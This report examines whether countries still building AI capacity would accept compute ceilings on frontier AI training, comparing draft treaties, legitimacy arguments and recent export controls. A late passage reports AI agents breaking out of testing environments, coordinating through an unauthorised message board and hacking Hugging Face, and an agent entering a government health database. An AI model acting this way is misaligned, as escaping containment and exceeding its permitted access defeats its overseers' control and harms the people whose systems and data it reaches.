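# Would countries still building AI capacity accept compute limits on frontier AI?

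## What a compute limit restricts and which countries it would bind

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model, or the chips that supply it. A compute limit forbids AI training runs, or clusters of chips, above a stated size. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several international agreements based on such limits. They want to hold back frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because they fear that a much stronger system could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon.

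A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train frontier models. These companies and their home states are the incumbents. Many other countries are late developers, still acquiring the chips, data centres and skills that large-scale training takes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a halt has to cover every country, late developers included, because otherwise the next-closest developer would carry on.

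Nobody has yet offered any state a compute treaty, so there is no direct evidence on whether late developers would accept one, meaning join it and comply with it for whatever reason. But the draft treaties include compute ceilings, which can be used to calculate what each draft would stop a given country from doing. The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, so these restrictions vary greatly between drafts.

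### Counting compute, and why anyone would regulate it

A developer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves, until it performs well on a huge body of text, images or other data. The adjusting is plain arithmetic, done by a cluster, which is many chips wired together to work on one job.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats size as a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and speed as a guide to how large a run the cluster's owner could attempt. Size is speed multiplied by time, so a slow cluster can finish a large run if it runs for long enough.

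The drafters all treat compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit abilities directly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and once tests reveal a dangerous ability, the dangerous model already exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests miss the kinds of failure nobody has thought to test for. A developer can, however, estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts.

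The other half of the case is that hardware is easier to police than software. Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it across a border, whereas large amounts of AI hardware are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. To track where the world's AI chips go, governments would have to watch only a handful of companies.

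Compute is still a rough measure of danger. The compute needed for a given capability falls over time, and all of these proposals provide for revising their limits.

### Bans, licences and speed limits

Proposals for compute limits combine rules of different strictness. The strictest rule bans any training run that uses more than a stated number of FLOP. Most proposals also set a lower threshold, above which a developer must report the run, obtain a licence or let inspectors watch. Some add a limit in FLOP per second, which can be applied to a cluster to restrict what its owner could train in a given time, or to a model in use to restrict how fast it works.

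The lowest proposed ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. Miotti (2023) proposed it in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, along with a duty on states to regulate everything above 10^21. Scher and colleagues chose the same ceiling two years later and added a tighter one, 10^23, for further training of existing models. Their draft also requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present for any run above 10^22 FLOP. The two 10^24 ceilings differ slightly because Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents, or the raw total if that is higher.

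At the other end, Aguirre would start with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP and require reports above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. The ceiling covers all the compute behind a model's output, including the compute used to run it. A separate cap of 10^20 FLOP per second applies to models in operation and does not limit the size of a training cluster.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and several co-authors, has the same ceiling of 10^27, according to a comparison of the main proposals' thresholds in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Miotti is therefore an author of proposals with both the lowest and the highest ceilings, two years apart.

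Koopmanschap and Barten list the middle figure, 10^25 FLOP, as a ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. In their own paper, Al Ramiah and colleagues write that regulatory proposals "often cite" this figure and that crossing it triggers "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap co-wrote both works, which gives the stricter reading some support, but the original wording is softer than a ban.

| Proposal | No training run above | Reporting, licence or inspection above | Limit on speed | Time for 10,000 H100 chips to reach the ceiling |
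|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | none | 3 days |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP; any cluster above 16 H100s | none | 3 days; 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, on the stricter reading | not stated | 10^20 FLOP per second, mentioned as an example | 29 days |
| *A Narrow Path*, as Koopmanschap and Barten list it | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^19 FLOP per second | 8 years |
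| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second, for models in use | 8 years |

### What ten thousand chips can do

The last column of the table is calculated for a hypothetical national programme with 10,000 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and several drafters use it as their standard of comparison. Its peak speed is 989 trillion (9.89×10^14) 16-bit operations, or FLOP, per second. Training runs fall short of this peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A reasonable assumption is 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second for each chip, about 40 per cent of the peak.

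Ten thousand such chips deliver 4×10^18 FLOP per second, or about 3.5×10^23 FLOP a day. They reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, 10^25 in 29 days, 10^26 in a little under ten months and 10^27 in about eight years. Each new generation of chips is faster, so the same number of chips takes less time.

A middle-income state can afford a programme of this size. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 of them would cost roughly $310 million before buildings and power. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a training run using all of them would reach the limit in less than a week. The state could train more than a hundred such models a year, but it could not spend a month of the cluster's full capacity on any one of them.

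A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would be tolerable for the same programme at first, but it would begin to restrict the programme when the state bought more chips or wanted to train for longer than a month.

A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not affect the programme at all, and for years to come it would restrict hardly anyone except the incumbents. To finish a run of that size in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 H100s working together. In early 2025, Aguirre noted that no model had yet used that much compute, but the largest runs have probably grown a good deal since then. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank working paper by Lokshin (2026), cites earlier research showing that the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled every six months since 2010. If that pace held at the frontier, the largest runs of late 2026 would use more than ten times as much compute as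 those of early 2025.

If the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* applies to a cluster's peak speed, however, the maximum of 10^19 FLOP per second is almost exactly 10,000 H100s. Nobody could then build a larger cluster, and one of the permitted size would take at least about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The speed limit would therefore be the main constraint, and a mid-sized national programme would reach it as soon as it ordered more chips.

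### What a country could still build and run

Most proposed limits apply to training a model rather than running it (inference). Scher and colleagues' plan would let people keep using existing models, including those it would no longer allow anyone to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had openly released the parameters of many of them, so any country with enough chips could run its own copy.

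A country could build something smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The example cluster could do that in nine days. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would forbid such a training run. Under a ceiling of 10^25, a late developer could use as much compute as DeepSeek did for V3, or the roughly 5×10^24 FLOP that OpenAI used for its open model gpt-oss-120B. Under a ceiling of 10^27, it could train anything its budget allowed.

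Many national programmes would rather adapt someone else's open model to local languages and uses. Scher and colleagues would limit this as well, capping further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, or about seven hours on the 10,000-chip cluster. From 10^22 FLOP, or about 42 minutes on the same cluster, developers would need approval from the American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and the agreement's technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

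The strictest limit in any of the drafts applies to hardware. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be housed at a declared site that inspectors can enter. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed that. Each state would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters and would have to update the register every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving AI chips. These duties would apply even if the owner never trained a model.

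The line is so low because small clusters can break a low ceiling. Sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week at peak speed, by the drafters' estimate, and in about 18 days at the more realistic rate. They would need roughly five years to reach 10^24, which is slow enough to be safe, but a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in only 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres down to about 10,000 H100s and that detection gets much harder below that size. Enforcing a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP therefore requires inspectors on the ground, in many countries and in quite modest buildings, whereas breaking a ceiling of 10^27 takes a facility that is hard to hide.

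### Which countries are late developers

A compute limit would affect late developers differently, depending on what they want to build and what they can build. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts developing countries and regions into four types by capability and political orientation. The "sovereignty-shaping" type, which has the most capability and the strongest wish for autonomy, includes India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

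These four are the states that a low ceiling would soon affect. In 2024, India approved a national AI mission with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission's plans include Indian foundation models, the large general models on which other applications build. It has deployed more than 38,000 GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100. If all of them matched the H100 and worked as one cluster, which is a generous assumption, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in 18 hours and 10^25 in about eight days. They would need just over two years to reach 10^27.

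Brazil has committed about 23 billion reais to its AI plan for 2024 to 2028, part of it for high-performance computing. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched a company, HUMAIN, in May 2025 to cover everything from data centres to models. Cai and Guan further divide the group into India and Brazil, which mainly seek influence over rules and agendas, and the two Gulf states, which use capital and energy to become regional computing hubs.

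Countries in the other three types mostly adopt AI made by others. Cai and Guan class most members of the African Union as "development-first"; Nigeria has 28 data centres, Kenya 19 and Rwanda three. The "rule-balancing" type consists mainly of South-East Asian states, which prefer flexible regional guidelines. The "external-embedding" type covers Pacific and Caribbean islands and other small economies that borrow their rules from abroad. For most of these countries, even a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would not forbid anything they can do today. They would, however, have to register clusters and give up the option of exceeding the ceiling later.

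The typology is a better guide to a country's ambition than to its training capacity, partly because the comparison table counts data centres and not chips. The report lists about 369 data centres in China and 296 in India, which would make the two look nearly equal. Egypt, with 13, is in the sovereignty-shaping group because it wants a national Arabic language model. Malaysia, with 115, is not in the group, although Lokshin names it with India and Brazil as the largest recipients of foreign data-centre investment among developing economies. Cai and Guan warn that their types describe a policy position at one moment and that a country may fit several.

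Some countries also fall outside the scheme. Armenia does not appear in the comparison table, yet Lokshin reports that it is deploying 50,000 GPUs, more than India's national mission has, in a $4 billion project. Lokshin discusses such projects as a possible way for a country to sell computing to customers abroad. A host country may have no model programme of its own, but it would still have to police its customers, because the proposal by Scher and colleagues makes each state responsible for every training run within its jurisdiction.

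China is the borderline case. Cai and Guan leave it out of their four types and group it with the United States and the European Union as powers whose rules reach into other countries. China's models make it an incumbent. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States stopped alone, and they propose that the two countries run the agreement together.

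China is much further behind in hardware and money. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which attributes to China 1.12 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Private AI investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Even so, if its chips match the H100, China has nearly four times as many as it would need to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. It could plausibly reach the highest of the proposed ceilings, which India could not do for now. A compute limit would therefore treat China as an incumbent, though it has counted as a developing country in other treaties and might ask for the same treatment here.

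### Rules based on measured capability

Some of the drafts also include limits based on what a model can do, alongside their compute ceilings. Miotti's treaty would ban AI at or above human level, however little compute went into it. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could order a pause in a monitored training run if the model showed worrying abilities.

Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger but would use them to update the compute threshold. Regulators could adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. They do not settle which tests would be suitable, and they call for a wide safety margin because the tests are still imprecise.

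A rule based only on capability would at first restrict late developers less than a compute limit would. A ban that begins at human-level AI would not affect a national programme well behind the frontier, and it would not forbid a training run merely for its size. But someone would have to choose the tests, and a model's score can depend on the language of the questions. A government paying for models in Hindi or Arabic would have good reason to want a say in which tests are used.

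## Legitimacy, and the argument that limits protect incumbents

A government accepts a rule if it signs and obeys it, even if it wanted a say in the rule and got none. Whether the rule is legitimate depends on whether those who made it had the right to make it. A country still building AI capacity could therefore accept a compute limit it thinks is illegitimate, or refuse to join one it thinks is legitimate.

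### Why states obey rules

Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, gives three reasons why anyone might obey a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and the belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mostly on fear and self-interest. They expect nearly all other states, including reluctant ones, to join a coalition led by the United States and China. Members might get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and holdouts might face sanctions.

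A country could join on those terms without conceding that Washington and Beijing have any right to cap its training runs. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, describe the same position in trade, where a weak democracy would lose so much by staying out of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that its membership is hardly voluntary. It is just as ordinary for a government to consider a compute limit legitimate but stay out because its own AI companies object, because it cannot staff the inspections, or because it expects to benefit from the added safety without joining.

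A country's reasons for complying matter because compliance from fear is expensive to maintain and unreliable. Hurd expects a system that rests on coercion to need heavy spending on surveillance and to get little compliance when nobody is looking, with each use of force making willing compliance less likely next time. Compliance from self-interest can also end if a country's interests change. These problems would be worst under a low compute ceiling, because small clusters can break it and the host government is best placed to find them. A treaty with a lower ceiling therefore depends more on governments believing in it.

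### What makes a rule legitimate

Hurd treats legitimacy as a belief, which a state can hold even about a thoroughly unjust rule. Buchanan and Keohane call this the sociological sense of legitimacy. They distinguish it from the normative sense, in which an institution has or lacks the right to rule regardless of what people think.

In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, the international lawyer Franck argues that states feel bound by a rule when they believe it was made and applied by "right process", and that four properties of the rule encourage that belief.

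One is determinacy, which means the text is clear enough that evading it would be embarrassing. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s, the American lawyers could have invoked a reservation that excluded from the court any matter the United States itself declared "domestic". They never did, and Franck suggests this was because no lawyer wanted to tell fifteen judges that attacking Nicaraguan harbours was a domestic affair.

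A FLOP ceiling is precise only if the treaty defines which computation counts. *Keep the Future Human* would add a model's original training to the total of anyone who fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular use). A ministry that adapted a foreign model already above the ceiling would therefore break the limit, however little computing it did itself. Scher and colleagues set a separate cap for further training, so the same project could be legal under their draft.

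Two other properties concern the source of a rule's authority. Symbolic validation means visible signs of authority, such as the blue helmets that lead stronger forces to defer to lightly armed UN peacekeepers. Adherence means that the rule was made through the community's accepted procedures, which start from the equality of states and their consent. A limit that most states negotiated together would have a better claim to both than one that two governments drafted and then opened for signature.

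Coherence matters most for late developers. A coherent rule treats like cases alike and bases any exceptions on distinctions in general use. Franck imagines a plan to forgive the debts of all countries whose names begin with A to M, which nobody would respect. Yet world trade rules have long let rich countries give preferential access to goods from the poorest ones, despite a general ban on favouritism. Franck thinks this exception is coherent because it serves the ban's purpose of increasing trade for all nations, and because many other rules also single out the least developed countries. Unequal duties can therefore be legitimate if the inequality serves the rule's purpose.

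Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard of legitimacy that people can apply while still disagreeing about justice. It has three criteria, which an institution can meet to varying degrees. The institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights. It must provide benefits that nobody could get otherwise, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better. Its conduct must also match its professed goals and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s was lenient toward countries with rich and powerful patrons. They also ask for information that outsiders can use, and for a way to revise the rules about who answers to whom.

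A compute limit is most open to challenge on its benefits. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that compute is a poor proxy for military danger. Ukraine's armed forces already use models with only millions of parameters, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading Nvidia chip. This is a serious objection to a compute limit presented as arms control, but a weaker one to the drafts described earlier, which are mainly meant to guard against a general system far stronger than today's.

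### The protection argument

The complaint that late developers could bring against a compute limit has four steps:

1. The limit stops newcomers at a level that incumbents have already passed.
2. Incumbents keep their trained models, their chips and their know-how.
3. Incumbents write the rule.
4. So the rule protects incumbents, whatever their motive.

The idea is much older than AI. *Kicking Away the Ladder* (Chang, 2002) takes its title from the nineteenth-century German economist Friedrich List, who compared Britain, when it preached free trade, to someone who climbs to the top and kicks away the ladder. Britain had protected its own industries heavily from 1721 until about 1860. The United States then did the same, and by Chang's account it was the most heavily protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. President Ulysses Grant predicted that the country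 would adopt free trade within 200 years, once protection had given it all it could. After 1945, the United States began urging free trade on poorer countries.

Chang wants the WTO to let developing countries use tariffs and subsidies more freely. He also warns against making them build institutions faster than the rich countries did, since institutions are costly to run. This warning applies directly to a draft that gives every state 120 days to find and register its clusters.

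His history has critics. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, his later book *Bad Samaritans* makes claims as strong as those he attacks. The dispute is largely over whether protection made countries rich. The ladder argument depends on that claim, because countries lose nothing by giving up protection that wouldn't have helped them. The link between compute and capability is firmer, because larger training runs have reliably produced more capable models. But the comparison fails in two other ways. Britain went on growing after it adopted free trade, whereas incumbents under a compute limit would also have to stop training larger models. And the drafters fear that a frontier model could threaten everyone's survival, which a tariff in one country does not.

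Step 4 includes the phrase "whatever their motive", and the economist Bruce Yandle explains how good and bad motives can produce the same rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he gives the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal alcohol when the bars were shut. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he adds that the bootleggers' influence shows in the details of a rule. They would never back a ban on drinking, because they want less competition but the same demand for alcohol. His warning signs include stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt whatever existed before the rule.

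His most relevant example is a company that the rule also restricted. In the early 1990s American courts and regulators limited logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres, but the restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and the company's profit for one quarter rose 81 per cent to $86.6 million. Chemical companies with substitutes to sell gained similarly from the ozone rules. A compute limit could likewise stop an AI company from building its next model and still leave the company better off, if the limit kept competitors from challenging the models it already sells.

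Gupta and Reddie apply the argument that limits protect incumbents to compute. They criticize American export controls and reporting thresholds, not a treaty, but they conclude that such thresholds become a barrier to entry in developing countries and force local developers to rent AI from abroad.

### One ceiling, three limits

How much of this argument holds depends on when a limit starts and what happens to existing models. Three hypothetical limits, all with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, illustrate this.

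States adopt the "early limit" when the largest model in the world has been trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, half the ceiling. They adopt the "freeze" or the "rollback" later, when incumbents have trained models with 5×10^26 FLOP, five times the ceiling. This tenfold increase takes only about 20 months at the historical pace of one doubling every six months. The freeze bans new runs above the ceiling but lets incumbents keep using and selling the models they have. The rollback bans the same runs and also requires incumbents to stop using every model above the ceiling.

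| | Have incumbents passed the ceiling? | What incumbents keep | Effect on a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early limit | No | Chips and know-how | Can match the largest model that anyone may train |
| Freeze | Yes | Chips, know-how and all their models | Held to a fifth of the compute behind the best models in use |
| Rollback | Yes | Chips, know-how and models below the line | Can match the largest model that anyone may use |

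Under the early limit, step 1 is false. The national programme with 10,000 H100 chips from the previous section could match the world's largest model in about five months of training. Incumbents would still have more hardware. A company with 290,000 such chips could train a model at the ceiling every ten days and run far more copies for customers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data in which the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had roughly 15 per cent. The limit would narrow this existing advantage by restricting what the extra chips can be used for.

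The freeze fits the argument almost perfectly. It has Yandle's grandfather clause, and the permanent gap it creates depends only on when a model finished training. It is hard to say whether that distinction is coherent in Franck's sense. If models above the line are dangerous, leaving them in use defeats the freeze's purpose. If years of use have shown them to be safe, a newcomer could ask to train one just like them. Scher and colleagues, whose own draft is a freeze, partly answer this by arguing that methods improve, so a new run of the same size would produce a stronger model than the old run did. That justifies stopping new runs that use new methods, but it does not clearly justify stopping a country that offers to repeat an old run, with the old methods, under inspection.

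A freeze might leave some newcomers closer to the front than no limit would. If the largest runs kept doubling every six months, in two years they would use 80 times the ceiling, and a country that could afford only 10^26 FLOP would be 80 times behind instead of five. But a country that planned to catch up by buying more compute would lose that chance under a freeze. Better methods could also close the gap, since newcomers' permitted models would improve while the old ones did not. However, incumbents could use the same methods below the ceiling. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on training algorithms, which would slow the one process that helps newcomers catch up.

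The rollback removes the incumbents' most visible advantage, but it is hard to verify because no company can prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Incumbents would also keep smaller models distilled from the large ones (trained on their outputs), unless the treaty adopted the counting rule in *Keep the Future Human*, which adds the large model's training compute to the small one's total. Late developers could lose models too, since some of those above the compute limit might be open models that their hospitals and ministries already run.

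Changing the ceiling's timing or scope does not affect step 3, which concerns who writes the rule. A freeze written by a council made up entirely of late developers would protect incumbents just as well, so who writes the rule has little bearing on its effect. It matters a good deal, however, for whether others will think the rule legitimate. The writer can also choose the number, and could set the ceiling just above its own next model.

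The drafts give late developers cause for concern on this point. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, an executive council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI may join the council, but the drafts are meant to limit how many parties must approve changes, so that the agreement can respond quickly. One example in *Keep the Future Human* begins with a request from the American executive branch that would apply to any company doing business in the United States or using chips made there. Even a treaty with equal votes would not fully solve the problem because, as Gupta and Reddie point out, when evaluators depend on a few firms for access, those firms influence which risks get attention and what evidence exists.

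### Three replies to the argument

A rule can benefit incumbents and still be justified. The owl restrictions protected owls, whatever their effect on lumber prices, and Yandle's theory explains who backs a rule but doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong. Buchanan and Keohane argue that rejecting every institution that falls short of full justice would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs working institutions. They add that powerful states generally threaten weak ones more when acting outside institutions than within them. For a late developer, the alternative to a lopsided treaty may be export controls on which it has no vote.

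This reply supports having a limit, but not choosing a freeze over a fairer limit that is equally safe. Buchanan and Keohane's own test depends on whether a better alternative is feasible, so incumbents would have to explain why they could not offer compensation, an exception subject to inspection, or a seat on the council.

Supporters of a limit can also argue that late developers share the risk. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) describes six ways much stronger AI could harm these countries: lost income, deadlier wars, entrenched dictatorship, mass manipulation, cultural subordination, and systems that escape human control and might cause human extinction. Several of these would probably hit poorer countries harder. Many of these countries have grown by selling cheap labour, for instance, and foreign companies could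 bring that work home and automate it. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) likewise argues that some AI risks fall disproportionately on less developed countries.

Only the last of the six harms gives every country roughly the same reason to want a limit. The others depend heavily on who owns the models and what they do with them, and a freeze leaves the strongest models with their present owners. A finance minister could read the passage on lost income as a reason to train a national model quickly. The reply is therefore most persuasive to governments that take loss of control seriously, and it supports an early limit or a rollback better than it supports a freeze.

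Finally, incumbents give up the most in the short run. They have large training runs planned and paid for, while most late developers would lose only the option of runs they cannot yet carry out. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. This is probably the strongest evidence against a purely selfish motive. But step 4 never depended on motive, and the balance of losses changes over time. Incumbents would lose their next few models but keep earning from the old ones. A late developer's loss would begin when it had the chips and engineers to exceed the ceiling, and would grow from then on.

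### What a late developer would ask

A government weighing a limit would want to know who gives something up first. Under a freeze, incumbents cancel training runs at once, but they may never have to give up anything they already have. The government would find a limit easier to defend at home if incumbents had to open their largest clusters to inspectors before anyone else had to register a server room.

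A country still building AI capacity would ask who decides on compute limits and to whom they answer. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A two-member council could be just as accountable, but only to two governments.

A late developer would ask how long the limit lasts. Scher and colleagues want theirs to hold until developers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. Someone has to judge when that point has been reached, and the countries with the most chips would then have a head start. A late developer therefore has an interest in a stated relaxation condition, meaning an event or finding that raises or ends the limit, and in how much capacity it will have by then.

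A country still building AI capacity would also ask what it gets in return for accepting limits. Mohanty (2024) reports in *Why We Need a Global AI Compact* that participants from the Global South at a 2023 summit in India already feared that scarce compute, export controls and licensing would hold back their development. A trade is possible, because *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists cooperation on AI governance among the things frontier states could hope to gain by sharing AI's benefits. To judge such an offer, a negotiator could apply the four tests of fairness in the AI economy that Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) propose in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*: who receives the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries end up with more capacity of their own. Access to a foreign company's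 model, for example, could benefit a country without adding to its own capacity.

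## What governments outside the frontier have experienced and said

Late developers already have some experience with limits set by others. In January 2025 the United States announced chip quotas for most of the world, then dropped the plan four months later. In June 2026 a US directive cut foreign nationals off from a leading American AI model.

At the United Nations and at summits, some governments have asked for access to chips, models and skills, some for a voice in writing the rules, and some for restraint. Restraint can apply to how people use AI, for instance in weapons, or to how developers train it. A compute limit is a restraint on training, and late developers said very little about such restraints in 2025 and 2026, so most of the evidence below is indirect.

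### Chip quotas by tier

The US Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in the last full week of Joe Biden's presidency. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so the department could set quotas for buyers almost everywhere. The framework sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Who was in it | What they could buy up to the end of 2027 |
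|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No national quota |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Israel and Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s per country, or twice that after a deal with Washington; approved companies could buy up to 320,000 |
| Third | Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and the Democratic Republic of Congo | Almost nothing, since the department would normally refuse a licence |

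The department sorted countries by their security ties to the United States, which put Switzerland in the same tier as Kenya. For the third tier it reused an existing embargo list, so the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has hardly any AI industry, was grouped with China for reasons unrelated to AI. This sorting would be hard to reconcile with Franck's test of coherence, which requires a rule to treat like cases alike.

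The quotas were loose compared with the strictest compute limits. At the realistic rate used earlier, a cluster of 50,000 H100s reaches 10^25 FLOP in about six days and 10^27 in 19 months. A buyer in the second tier could order roughly 1,700 H100s a year without needing a licence or using any of the national quota. A cluster of that size reaches 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling Scher and colleagues proposed, in 17 days.

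The quotas would still have constrained the more ambitious programmes. The GPUs in India's national mission equal about three-quarters of a default quota, and Armenia's project alone would have used up a full quota. The framework also required a licence to export the unpublished parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of these duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. One of its stated reasons was that the tiers would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The administration also wanted to sell more chips, so it had another motive for criticizing the tiers. Still, it is unusual for the government that would have run such a system to concede that ranking countries harms diplomatic relations.

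Individual deals replaced the quotas. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to each of two companies, Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN and Abu Dhabi's G42. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each approval allowed more computing power than the default quota for an entire country. A presidential order had already made exports a policy goal in July 2025. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the order seeks worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models to keep the United States dominant.

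A government that resented the quotas might feel quite differently about a compute treaty that also stopped the next American model, because the quotas restricted only buyers and left American companies free to build clusters of any size at home. Late developers did learn that Washington could write a rule for most of the world without their consent and cancel it just as quickly. The Gulf states also learned that they could do better by bargaining alone.

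### Losing access to a model

The June 2026 directive concerned Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and applied to foreign nationals. When an exporter changes its policy, a country keeps the chips it has already bought, but it can lose access to a closed model overnight because the model runs on servers that its maker or a cloud company controls. A country that has its own copy of an open model does not face that risk.

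A low compute limit would make countries that are late to develop AI more dependent on other people's models, because they couldn't train large ones of their own. After the June 2026 cut-off, they have good reason to ask whether a promise of access would last. The cut-off strengthens the case for national models and for open ones. It might also lead a country to ask for more in return for accepting a limit, though it doesn't by itself make a country hostile to limits.

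### The call for a slowdown

By September 2026, the heads of two incumbents, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

Their appeals followed a run of alarming incidents. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents broke out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia does not train frontier models, so this is some evidence that countries outside the frontier share the risk. But a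 database intrusion is far less serious than a threat to everyone's survival, and a government could respond to it with better computer security.

President Trump called such worries a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. China's president, Xi Jinping, offered developing economies open-source AI. His offer is attractive to a late developer because it promises access and requires no restraint in return. A country that accepts keeps the models it downloads, but it depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best ones.

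CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports analysts' view that India is not yet pushing the frontier, so its more immediate concern is adopting AI more widely and managing the consequences. On that view, a slowdown at the frontier would do India little harm, but it isn't a priority either. Indian commentators have argued both for and against a pause, and one demand is that a pause must not preserve the American and Chinese lead.

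That demand is the closest thing in the debate to a late developer's terms for accepting a compute limit, but it comes from commentators and does not commit the Indian government. Taken at face value, it rules out a freeze but would be compatible with an early limit or a rollback. If India counted chips and data centres as well as models in the "lead", a limit on training alone would not satisfy it.

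### In the Security Council

France convened the Security Council on 23 September 2026 to discuss AI and international security. The Center on International Cooperation calls the meeting the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Four outsiders briefed the members: Altman, Amodei, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

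The briefers made more specific proposals than the governments did. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (Xinhua, 2026) described Amodei's plan, which starts with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The plan also includes ways for states to check one another's frontier models and common standards for testing them. Altman wanted shared standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for reporting incidents. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

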